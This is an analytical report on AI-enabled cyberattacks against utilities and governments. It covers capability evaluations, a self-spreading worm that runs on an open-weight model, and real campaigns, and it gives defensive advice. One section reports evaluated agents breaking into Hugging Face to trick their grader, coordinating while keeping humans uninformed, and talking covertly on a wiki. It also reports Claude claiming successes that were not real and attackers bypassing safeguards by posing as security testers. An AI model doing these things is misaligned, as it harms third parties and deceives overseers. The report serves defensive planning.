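The tests measured planning rather than execution, and a plan that is correct on paper can still fail because a valve sticks, an engineer has changed a setting since the drawings were made, or someone in the control room notices. Frenos also supplied the information about the targets, so the results show more about what a model can do with knowledge of a plant than about whether it could acquire that knowledge. This matters to the earlier dispute about whether the need for site knowledge will keep protecting utilities. If the three best models can turn facts about a plant into a workable plan nine times in ten, that protection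 depends heavily on keeping those facts away from intruders.

In the other October test, which covered actual operation in a laboratory, AI models met every objective on industrial systems they hadn't seen before. The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone, but no test has yet combined planning, operation and a staff trying to keep the plant running.

Sabin writes that the most advanced models are "suddenly" capable of planning such attacks. A single round of tests can't show that the change was sudden, because it includes no earlier scores. None of the scores she gives falls between 36% and roughly 90%, which fits the idea that three models have crossed a threshold and the rest haven't, but would also fit several more ordinary explanations. A model may score badly because it lacks the skill or because its safeguards make it refuse, and the overall scores don't distinguish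 between the two. Since Frenos didn't name the models, outsiders can't check which were newest or repeat the work. They can't, for example, investigate the odd result that an open-weight model beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier.

The scores may also be too low. Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, said that the researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and that a more capable one might have improved their performance. He also argued that AI could map an industrial network and look for weaknesses without the time pressure human hackers face. This would help an attacker against a small utility that checks its logs once a week, but a planning test cannot measure it.

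### A worm that runs on an open-weight model

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version has tighter limits on high-risk security work. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. To get the performance that AISI measured, an ordinary criminal would therefore have to bypass the safeguards, steal the model or find another model without safeguards.

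*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), by researchers at the University of Toronto and three other institutions, describes an experiment with a computer worm, which is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms try the same fixed set of attacks on every machine, but this one uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. It runs the model on machines it has already taken over, so further infections cost the attacker nothing.

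The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment fifteen times, for seven days each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

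The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable, built in containment features, and didn't try to make the worm stealthy. The worm spread to only about three new machines a day, which would have given an attentive defender plenty of time to respond. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can adapt and spread without a person directing it, but very weak evidence that it could do so unnoticed.

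The main lesson is that no company can cut the worm off, because it doesn't use any company's service. Arresting the person who released it or seizing their server, one of the usual ways to end an attack, would not help much either, since machines with suitable chips could keep supplying the worm's copies with a working model. A small waterworks may not own a machine powerful enough to run the model. Copies on its network would then depend on a connection to a machine elsewhere, and the utility could cut them off by blocking unexpected outgoing traffic.

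The paper calls the worm "a fundamentally new threat". The experiment partly supports the claim about new attacks and new attackers. The worm has no human operator after release, and it removes a remedy that investigators rely on. But it spread through common weaknesses in company networks, and defenders could still stop it by dividing the network, replacing stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing fixes. The experiment can't show whether the ability rose smoothly or crossed a threshold, because we have no series of earlier worms of this type to compare it with.

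Fixes would have to arrive sooner, though. The worm used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. A utility that needs thirty days to test an update would give such a worm a month to exploit the flaw.

The danger of such a worm depends largely on the model inside it, and an attacker can swap in a better model whenever one is published. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four or five months earlier on a set of 70 separate hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. In early 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The 2026 gap was wider on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. So open-weight models seem to gain individual skills faster than the ability to combine them into a whole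 attack.

If the shorter lag held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks early in 2027, and on whole networks later. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat even the earlier jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

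## What recorded attacks show

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, describes how the hackers manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions "with minimal human oversight". Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, the targets were government agencies, financial institutions, technology firms and chemical manufacturers, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human involvement.

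Claude sometimes reported successes that weren't real, or presented public information as a discovery. The Blaze's *AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's remark that this required "careful validation of all claimed results", and adds that the hackers didn't get into every target. The trade news site CyberScoop later noted that researchers thought the "autonomous" campaign had still needed significant human work.

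The 80–90% figure is best understood as a measure of labour saved. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided that checking the AI's claims doesn't use up the time saved. That would greatly increase the volume of a familiar kind of espionage. The figure covers only tactical work, not decisions about whom to spy on and why. The HACCA researchers, writing in Just Security, suggested that the campaign could be a state "tinkering with autonomous capabilities piecemeal".

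Anthropic was well placed to judge how the work was divided between the hackers and the model, because it supplied the model and could examine how they had used it. It was less able to assess the damage inside the victims' networks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model appearing capable, though publicizing that criminals and spies can misuse it would be an unusual way to promote it.

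### Taiwan, July 2026

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli AI company, published a report on a four-day intrusion into an Asian government. Dream had found the attackers' working files in an online archive. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against its agencies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

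According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT's summary of Dream's findings, the attackers' system worked in 12 waves, with up to eight sub-agents running at once. It mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts, copied at least 2,564 personnel records and secured lasting access to government systems. Each sub-agent had its own target or technique, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, and the attackers had built the system on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. CyberScoop reported that they got past the AI models' safeguards by describing the work as authorised security testing.

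Accounts differ on whether the attackers broke into energy companies, the question that matters most for infrastructure. CBINEWS wrote that they had broken into at least seven, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that the intrusion had "moved into" them. But Exploring ChatGPT, which follows Dream's report most closely, describes only reconnaissance of the energy companies and a nuclear safety agency. Reconnaissance can mean no more than listing a company's websites and checking them for weaknesses. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the agents studied energy companies, but not the claim that they got in.

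Accounts of the agents' autonomy differ too. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed this was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. It also quotes the digital ministry, which described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* uses the phrase "near-autonomous". These descriptions are compatible if people set up the system and did some conventional hacking, while the agents carried out most of each wave. If so, the campaign was more autonomous than the one in 2025, but people still directed it.

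The ministry said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). If Dream is right about the stolen records, "handled" must mean that they dealt with the intrusion afterwards rather than prevented it.

In two other campaigns from 2026, attackers divided the work with AI in different ways. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found targets, gathered attack tools and started attacks without further help, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. One person could hardly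 have pursued so many targets by hand. This is the best recorded example of the labour argument for a discontinuity, although the number of targets doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

### ARTEX

The hackers in these campaigns had to assemble their own systems. ARTEX is a ready-made system that a developer released for free in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that specialised agents carry out. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one.

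The FBI listed victims in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and other industries. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (a system administrator's powers) in under three hours. A water utility that takes eight hours to act on an alarm at night would respond at least five hours too late to prevent that, although the intruder might still be only in the office network.

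Most of the specific harm on record is data theft. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Martin writes that ARTEX was also reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission. The FBI first wrote in its alert that a compromise of ConnectWise, a backup service, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version in which the incident had led only to "attempted sign-ins", so a victim count based on the first version would be up to 2,250 too high.

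#### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its title is a fair summary of the multiplier framing. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving ARTEX or similar frameworks. The agency wrote that the tools these agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has, as Martin reports. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

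The FBI lists similar weaknesses as entry points, including weak administrator passwords, passwords left in a website's code, leaked login details and well-known types of flaw in web applications. Ordinary security software also blocked some attempts to move from machine to machine. These findings should count against the idea that this is a new kind of attack.

The recorded attacks don't show that the multiplier is small, though. The NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Under Lohn's formula, an attacker who learns from failures needs far fewer attempts, so he can do far more damage through the same weaknesses.

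The recorded attacks also don't reflect the best models available. ARTEX can work with Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were cheap and capable enough and would help with anything presented as security testing. Reports from the autumn of 2026 therefore show what attackers did with inexpensive models, but can't show what the same attackers would do with a model as good as GPT-6 Astra.

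The spread of ARTEX suggests that attackers will keep such tools once they have them. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already made copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About nine in ten first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures how widely available ARTEX was rather than how much crime it was used for.

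#### How much people directed the attacks

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks" on several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration has ordered agencies to use for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so the FBI wasn't claiming that the attackers had machines cleverer than people.

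The phrase "largely automated" doesn't specify what people did. For details of ARTEX, the notice refers readers to the November alert, which says ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". A person therefore still sets the attack's objective, and the software can do most of the rest. ThreatRoundup summarises this as people picking the targets and supervising the runs. Picking the targets is consistent with the FBI's wording, but supervising the runs implies closer involvement than the FBI described.

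The FBI's phrase also describes what the software requires of its users, which may differ from what they do. A cautious criminal might watch every step of an attack that could run without him. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that at least some of them do watch. So ARTEX nearly fits the claim that AI brings a new kind of attacker, but it falls short because people still supply the purpose.

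The FBI counted government and law enforcement among the critical infrastructure sectors, so the notice's phrase "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" needn't mean power stations or waterworks. Faisal (2026) points out in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* that the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents or estimate of losses. Earlier that week, according to Skinner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations.

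### Water and power

In the summer of 2026, hackers disrupted physical services at small American water systems. Most of these systems had exposed controllers with weak passwords, and in mid-August CBINEWS reported no evidence that the attackers had used AI.

Around the time those attacks began, hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin describes. The shutdown didn't affect the wider electricity supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. He also said that important facts about the British case were still unknown, including the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached.

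AI may still have played a part in the water attacks. The AI-generated script that US agencies warned about in August could have shortened the attackers' preparation without leaving any sign of AI in the towns' systems. But attackers can guess a factory-set password without AI, so these attacks are poor evidence that AI was decisive.

For planners, the water attacks show that how much harm an attack does can be almost unrelated to how sophisticated it is. The agents in Taiwan coordinated their work across 21 government systems and obtained personnel files, while attackers with a list of exposed controllers left whole towns boiling their water. Someone with physical access may not need a computer at all. In early September, Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) set the latest news about AI agents beside two recent cases of people physically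 sabotaging power infrastructure in Germany.

### Whether attacks are increasing

Martin's September remark that attacks had not risen in step with software fixes was his own, not an official's, though it appeared in an article about a post by the NCSC's Dave Chismon. The same month, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, sounded more alarmed. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that "the wave is coming" and reported that AI-enabled attacks were already having a measurable effect on the FBI's figures. Those figures cover digital crime in general, so they may not reflect attacks on infrastructure.

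Martin reported that experts had still seen no such rise on 3 November. The NCSC announced one only three weeks later. Delay may partly explain the difference, because victims have to notice and report an attack before an agency can see a trend.

The statements are also about different quantities. Attackers who used to work by hand can switch to ARTEX without attacking anyone new. Suppose a country suffers 100 serious intrusions a month, and the number involving AI agents rises from 5 to 40 while the total stays the same. The NCSC could correctly report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks while an expert who counted all intrusions correctly reported no rise. To show that harm had jumped, the NCSC would also need to publish the total and the number of attacks that succeeded.

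The timing is consistent with the frameworks having caused the rise, since ARTEX came out in July and the increase began in September. But the NCSC mentioned several competing frameworks, and capable open-weight models were also becoming cheaper. The trend covers only two months and comes without figures, so it could be either a sudden jump or the start of a steady increase.

### Attacks by models under evaluation

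Unlike the attacks described so far, nobody intended the summer's break-ins by models under evaluation. The developers or their contractors had given the models a task, and the models went beyond the systems they were supposed to use. According to Martin, the break-ins involved Google's and Meta's models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat conference that its agents had broken into the company's systems, CBINEWS reported. They apparently did so because Hugging Face might hold information they could use to trick the automatic system that graded their work. According to the Center for AI Safety, one agent handed out tasks so that the others wouldn't duplicate work, and the attack grew to eight workstreams. Some agents questioned the attack, but most took part and none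 alerted a human. When one suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner, another replied that it must not contact the owner.

Machine reported that in September, researchers from a group called Collusion found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to communicate. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported further attacks later that month. However, an agent's claim about its origin is weak evidence, particularly on a public website.

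These incidents are better evidence of a new kind of attacker than any of the criminal campaigns. The Hugging Face agents chose a target nobody had given them, then organised and carried out the attack without direction. An investigator who started by asking which state or gang would want to break into Hugging Face would have been looking for the wrong kind of attacker.

The support is limited in two ways. People had started the agents, given them their task and provided the computers they ran on, so the agents were not able to sustain themselves after escaping. The methods were also mostly basic and familiar. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* names three methods in its title, all of which human hackers use every day. No human intended the attacks, which was new, but a well-protected organisation wouldn't have needed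 a new defence to keep the agents out.

None of this involved a power station or a waterworks. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed useful for their task, and few tasks would make a town's water pumps useful in the same way. Companies that hold software, data or login details for many other organisations look more exposed. A utility could be affected through one of those suppliers even if no attacker targeted it.

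These incidents are unusually well recorded, because a developer usually has records of what its agents did and what messages they exchanged, whereas the victim of a criminal has to reconstruct the attack from traces. Piracy Monitor lists accounts that AISI, OpenAI and the testing company Irregular published in August. But the developers decide how much of the record to release, and the discoveries in September suggest that the first disclosures were incomplete.

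### What case reports can't show

| Case | Main accounts | What people did | Targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Set up and supervised the operation, checked results | About 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers | Break-ins at some targets |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Dream, Taiwan's digital ministry | Set up the agents and did some conventional hacking | Government bodies; reconnaissance of energy companies | 85 accounts cracked, at least 2,564 personnel records stolen |
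| ARTEX, from August 2026 | FBI, NCSC | Set the objective; supervision probably varied | Many sectors, including energy and healthcare | Data on about 67,000 people stolen; some downtime |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Sabin, CBINEWS | Unknown; no evidence of AI in mid-August | Dozens of small towns | Altered water pressure, precautionary boil-water notices |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI, Center for AI Safety | Started the agents and gave them a different task | A company that hosts AI models and data | A break-in |

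The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Dream learned about the Taiwan campaign because it found the attackers' files, and the ministry confirmed it after a report in the Financial Times. If the attackers had protected their archive, the case might have remained unknown outside the government, or altogether.

The record could be heavily biased towards noisy attacks. The NCSC and the FBI both described the frameworks as noisy, and the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. If attackers carried out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders noticed half of the noisy ones but only one in twenty of the quiet ones, the record would contain 50 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones. An analyst relying on that record would conclude that about 90% of AI attacks are noisy, when the true share is half.

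Some of the FBI's methods for recognising ARTEX work best against attackers who use it carelessly. Its traffic sometimes contains the word "artex", but the FBI warned that attackers can replace such labels with harmless-sounding ones like "authorized". Publishing these signs may also distort later counts, because organisations will detect attacks they would have missed before. Reported ARTEX incidents could then rise in early 2027 even if the number of attacks fell.

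Which framing fits the July attacks depends on who carried them out, and that is uncertain. Neither Taiwan nor Dream would say where the attackers came from, though experts suspected China and OODA Loop reported strong evidence that the attackers used simplified Chinese. If they worked for a capable state, AI saved that state labour on something it could already do. If they were amateurs, AI gave weak attackers skills they had never had, which is much closer to a discontinuity. Free tools such as ARTEX make attribution harder, because finding one in a network doesn't narrow down who put it there.

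Establishing that AI was involved at all can be just as hard. In November, a series of failures hit American services just as the FBI published its first ARTEX alert. They included a Microsoft 365 outage and an hours-long national halt to flights. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that no evidence connected the failures to ARTEX and that technical faults explained several of them. In early December, US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to break into CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal. The FBI's notice the next day didn't link those breaches to ARTEX. A list of "AI attacks" compiled from headlines could easily include the halt to flights and omit a real intrusion that nobody had traced.

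The evidence of AI involvement differs most between data theft and disruption of physical services. The campaigns in which AI clearly carried out most of the operation led to stolen records, cracked accounts and some downtime. The attacks that changed water pressure or stopped a power plant have no confirmed link to autonomous agents. In Monterrey, an AI model looked for a way from the office network to the control systems but got no further than a login page.

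This pattern is consistent with the view that a lack of industrial knowledge still holds attackers back, but also with AI-assisted attackers having so far mostly wanted money and secrets. Data theft may also be preparation for a later attack. The Taiwan attackers took information about internal infrastructure as well as personnel files, and in the Frenos tests the best models turned facts about a plant into a workable plan about nine times in ten. Investigators will record the theft of a utility's engineering drawings as a data breach even if the intruder plans to use them in an attack.

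## Preparedness measures under each framing

Two managers at a regional water utility could read the same evidence and write different plans, depending on which framing they accept. A manager who accepts the multiplier framing expects familiar attacks to come faster and more often, and spends most of the budget on fixing the vulnerabilities those attacks exploit. One who accepts the discontinuity framing expects an AI agent to get in eventually whatever the utility does, perhaps in the same week as it gets into fifty other utilities, and so spends more on keeping water flowing after a breach.

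### Closing the openings

In its post of 1 December, the NCSC asked technical teams to deal with internet-facing systems, legacy equipment and the security of their wider networks. KBY Technologies says in its account of the post that "none of this is new advice" and that the NCSC admits this. The advice follows from the multiplier framing, because old remedies should work if attackers use old weaknesses. But the deadline has changed, and the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

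Suppose the maker of the utility's remote-access gateway publishes one serious fix a month, and attackers need a day to turn each into a working attack. If the utility takes 30 days to install a fix, attackers can exploit the gateway on 29 days out of every 30. If it takes two days, they can do so on only one day in 30. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, AI is cutting the time attackers need "from days to hours", so even two days may soon be too slow.

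The utility will also have more fixes to install. The Record reported an NCSC warning that AI could quickly expose flaws that would once have taken years to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*, the agency's advice includes automatic updates, even for embedded devices, the small computers built into equipment. Automatic updates are sensible for the security camera at the utility's gate but dangerous for the controller on the chlorine pump. Updating the controller may mean stopping the pump, so the utility has to wait until it can spare the pump. An engineer must then check that the plant's own program still works as before, and be ready to restore the old software if it doesn't. An untested update could interrupt the town's water supply just as an attacker could. The NCSC allows for this by advising organisations that can't update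 automatically to rank fixes by risk.

In its December notice, the FBI advised removing the weaknesses that lie on paths to critical systems, "rather than simply working down generic severity lists", because AI-driven attacks rapidly chain minor misconfigurations together. At the utility, a supplier portal might reveal staff usernames, one of those employees might reuse an old password, and her account might give access to a server connected to both the office and control networks. A scanner could rate each problem as minor, but together they could give an attacker access to the pumps. The utility can break the chain by fixing whichever problem is easiest. An hour of work on that server could protect the utility more than a week of fixing severe flaws in a machine that offers no path to critical systems.

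Taking a system off the internet is better than patching it quickly, because if nobody can reach it from outside, it matters much less how fast attackers work or whether a fix exists. This alone would have protected most of the American towns whose controllers anyone could reach. But people usually connect systems for a reason. An on-call engineer may need to check a distant pumping station at night, or a supplier may maintain its equipment remotely. The NCSC suggests moving many such systems behind identity checks or a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only authorised users. The utility then has one entry point instead of many, but the VPN itself faces the internet and needs patching within hours.

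Some equipment no longer gets security fixes. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told organisations to replace such technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. New Zealand's NCSC lists replacement as a short-term measure, which is realistic for office computers. But if the utility has 200 old controllers and can replace four a month without interrupting supply, the work will take more than four years. Even the multiplier plan therefore assumes some compromise in the meantime. KBY's version of the NCSC's advice is to assume that any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor may already be compromised.

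Passkeys work against fast attackers because there is no password to guess. The user's device proves that it holds a secret key without sending the key, so a fake login page can't collect it. KBY's list recommends passkeys wherever possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere. Control rooms are harder to secure. Operators may share a login so that whoever is nearest can act in an emergency, and an old controller may accept only a short password. The utility can instead protect the computer that staff use to reach the controller.

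Programs have accounts too, and the FBI warns that attackers are taking over these accounts because their activity blends into normal business. A program that copies pump readings to the office every night may have used the same password for ten years, and its account may have permission to change settings as well as read them. The FBI recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. A thief could do little with a credential that lasted ten minutes and allowed only reading.

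The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its baseline standards, KBY reports. The NCSC also warned against treating the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Basic security measures should therefore still stop many attackers. But Zero Energy followed many good practices, and the Astra models got through its defences in every run they finished, so utilities can't assume basic measures will always be enough.

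### Planning for an intruder who gets in

A manager who assumes compromise plans for an agent that is already in the office network. Staff must work out how they would notice it, how far it could go and whether it could delete the backups. The FBI recommends restricting backup platforms and administrators' consoles to trusted networks, so that an intruder with an ordinary employee's account can't reach them. Engineering drawings deserve similar protection, because the best models in the Frenos tests could turn facts about a plant into a workable attack plan.

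Many organisations pay specialists to try to break into their systems about once a year. The FBI points out that such tests measure resilience only against attacks at human speed, and recommends automated testing as well. A utility could test its office network every night. It shouldn't do the same to a running plant, where unexpected traffic can stop a controller, so it would need to test spare controllers on a workbench instead.

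The HACCA report suggests using honeypots, or decoy systems, to detect agents. The utility could set up a fake chlorine controller that no employee has reason to open, and treat every login attempt as an alarm. Current attack frameworks search exhaustively, so they may well try it. Unlike much other monitoring, a decoy can catch an agent that makes no technical mistakes. But later agents may learn to recognise decoys, and the HACCA report describes its countermeasures as "illustrative starting points rather than validated solutions".

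Detecting an attack is of little use if the response takes hours. The FBI wants organisations to automate core containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and have staff review the results afterwards. A rule that disables any account that touches the fake controller would act in seconds. The FBI justifies automation by the speed of attacks, a reason that also applies for a manager who accepts only the multiplier framing. New Zealand's NCSC also advises organisations to be able to detect and contain malicious activity across their networks.

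How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Suppose a rule raises 50 false alarms a year. If each one locks an employee out for an hour, the utility loses 50 hours of work. If each one disconnects the control network and puts two engineers on a 12-hour emergency shift, the utility loses 1,200 hours and puts the water supply at risk 50 times. An attacker who learned about the rule could also trigger it on purpose.

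Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counts 102 suspicious internet addresses on the FBI's list. The FBI advises checking each address before blocking it, because cloud providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used in October may now belong to a legitimate business. A utility that blocked the whole list automatically might cut off one of its suppliers.

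### Chismon's case against automating freely

Dave Chismon described the general problem in September, in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner, so it can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often get no such signal. If a utility blocks a suspicious login and nothing happens, it may have stopped an intruder or a contractor with a legitimate reason to log in.

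Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may only waste the attacker's time, whereas a failed defensive action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon's examples, as Martin reports, include a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

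A better AI model would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't settle who is accountable for the remaining ones. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) identify a similar gap in the rules for energy systems and smart grids. They argue that existing security and AI governance assumes people remain central to decisions, which is no longer true when software defends a network at machine speed.

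Other official statements are more hopeful, although none is a direct reply to Chismon. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, an earlier joint piece by the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, described how AI could help harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response. According to Just Security, the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to scale up network defence. Martin notes that Chismon's agency is building Cyber Shield. These examples show that governments want automated defence, but not that they know how to make it safe. Chismon calls that problem unsolved, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it.

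*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side gains. Chismon's argument is strongest for actions on live systems and weaker for work done away from them. A defender looking for flaws in a copy of the gateway's software gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because the exploit either works or doesn't. After repairing the copy, the defender can run the exploit again. It is much harder to show that the repaired gateway will do everything else the utility needs.

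The FBI's advice also avoids part of his objection, because a simple rule can disable an account without an AI agent deciding what to do. Someone at the utility still has to weigh the action, but can do so in advance by choosing the rule and accepting responsibility for its errors. The HACCA researchers likewise consider narrow defensive tools with limited permissions less risky than broadly capable agents.

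Chismon's post offers five criteria for judging whether to automate an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the water utility, they might lead to these decisions:

| Automatic action | Cost of a mistake | How to undo it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a contractor's login | One person can't work | A phone call | Automate |
| Isolate an office laptop | One employee loses a few hours | Check it and reconnect it | Automate |
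| Cut the link between the office and control networks | The office loses plant data, and supply may suffer if the plant depends on the link | Check both networks and reconnect them | Automate once staff have practised without the link |
| Update a pump controller | The pump may stop or misbehave | Reload the old software on site | Test first |
| Stop the chlorine pump | Customers may drink untreated water | Impossible once they have drunk it | Leave to an operator |

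### Running the plant without the network

Cutting the link between the office and plant networks would do most to protect the pumps, but the utility can only do it safely if the plant can run in isolation. A false alarm would cause an outage unless the plant can manage for three days without the office, in which case it would only be an inconvenience. Practising isolation therefore makes automatic containment much safer, and weakens Chismon's objection where it matters most.

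The plant may depend on the office network in unnoticed ways. For example, the control-room computers might check operators' passwords against an office server, so cutting the link would lock them out. The utility can find such problems by disconnecting the two networks on a quiet day, with engineers ready to reconnect them. It also needs offline copies of the programs on its controllers, because an intruder may have altered the ones in use.

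Isolation won't help if the controllers are compromised. Staff then have to open valves and start pumps by hand, which takes many more people. Suppose the utility has 40 pumping stations and one crew can keep five running. It would need eight crews on each shift, or 24 for three shifts a day. With only six crews, it could put two on each shift and keep ten stations running.

Managers need to choose those ten stations before an attack. In 2024 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology proposed that infrastructure sectors define a minimum level of service to maintain even during a severe failure. A water utility might promise enough pressure for hospitals and fire hydrants, and some safe drinking water for every household, while letting car washes and golf courses wait. It could then calculate how many crews it needs to meet that minimum and test whether it can do so,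 which is much harder with a general claim of resilience. The minimum is useful whether a person, an AI agent or a flood causes the failure.

The utility could lose this ability without any attack. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are mainly concerned with AI that operators install themselves. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. If the utility lets AI schedule its pumps and doesn't replace the operators who retire, in five years it may have nobody who remembers how to do the job by hand.

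Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI becomes too embedded to change cheaply. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also note that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. If a utility's security AI runs in a distant data centre, for example, cutting the plant's outside connections may also cut off its automated defence.

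The utility also has to protect any AI assistant it uses against hidden instructions. The FBI says that any system that reads untrusted material should be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval. It wants the system's design to enforce this, because an instruction to be careful is only text, which an attacker could try to override.

### Attacks on many utilities at once

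Emergency plans often assume that other utilities are unaffected. A utility may expect to borrow crews from a neighbour, hire a specialist firm and buy spare controllers from the manufacturer. Suppose ten utilities plan to hire the same firm, which has three recovery teams, and each recovery takes one team five days. Each plan would work if only one utility were hit, but if all ten lose their control systems together, the last will not recover until day 20.

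In a joint exercise, utilities, suppliers and government work through the same scenario and can find out, before an attack, who has promised the same crew, generator or spare part to several places. They also have to agree on who gets help first, which is difficult to do for the first time during an emergency.

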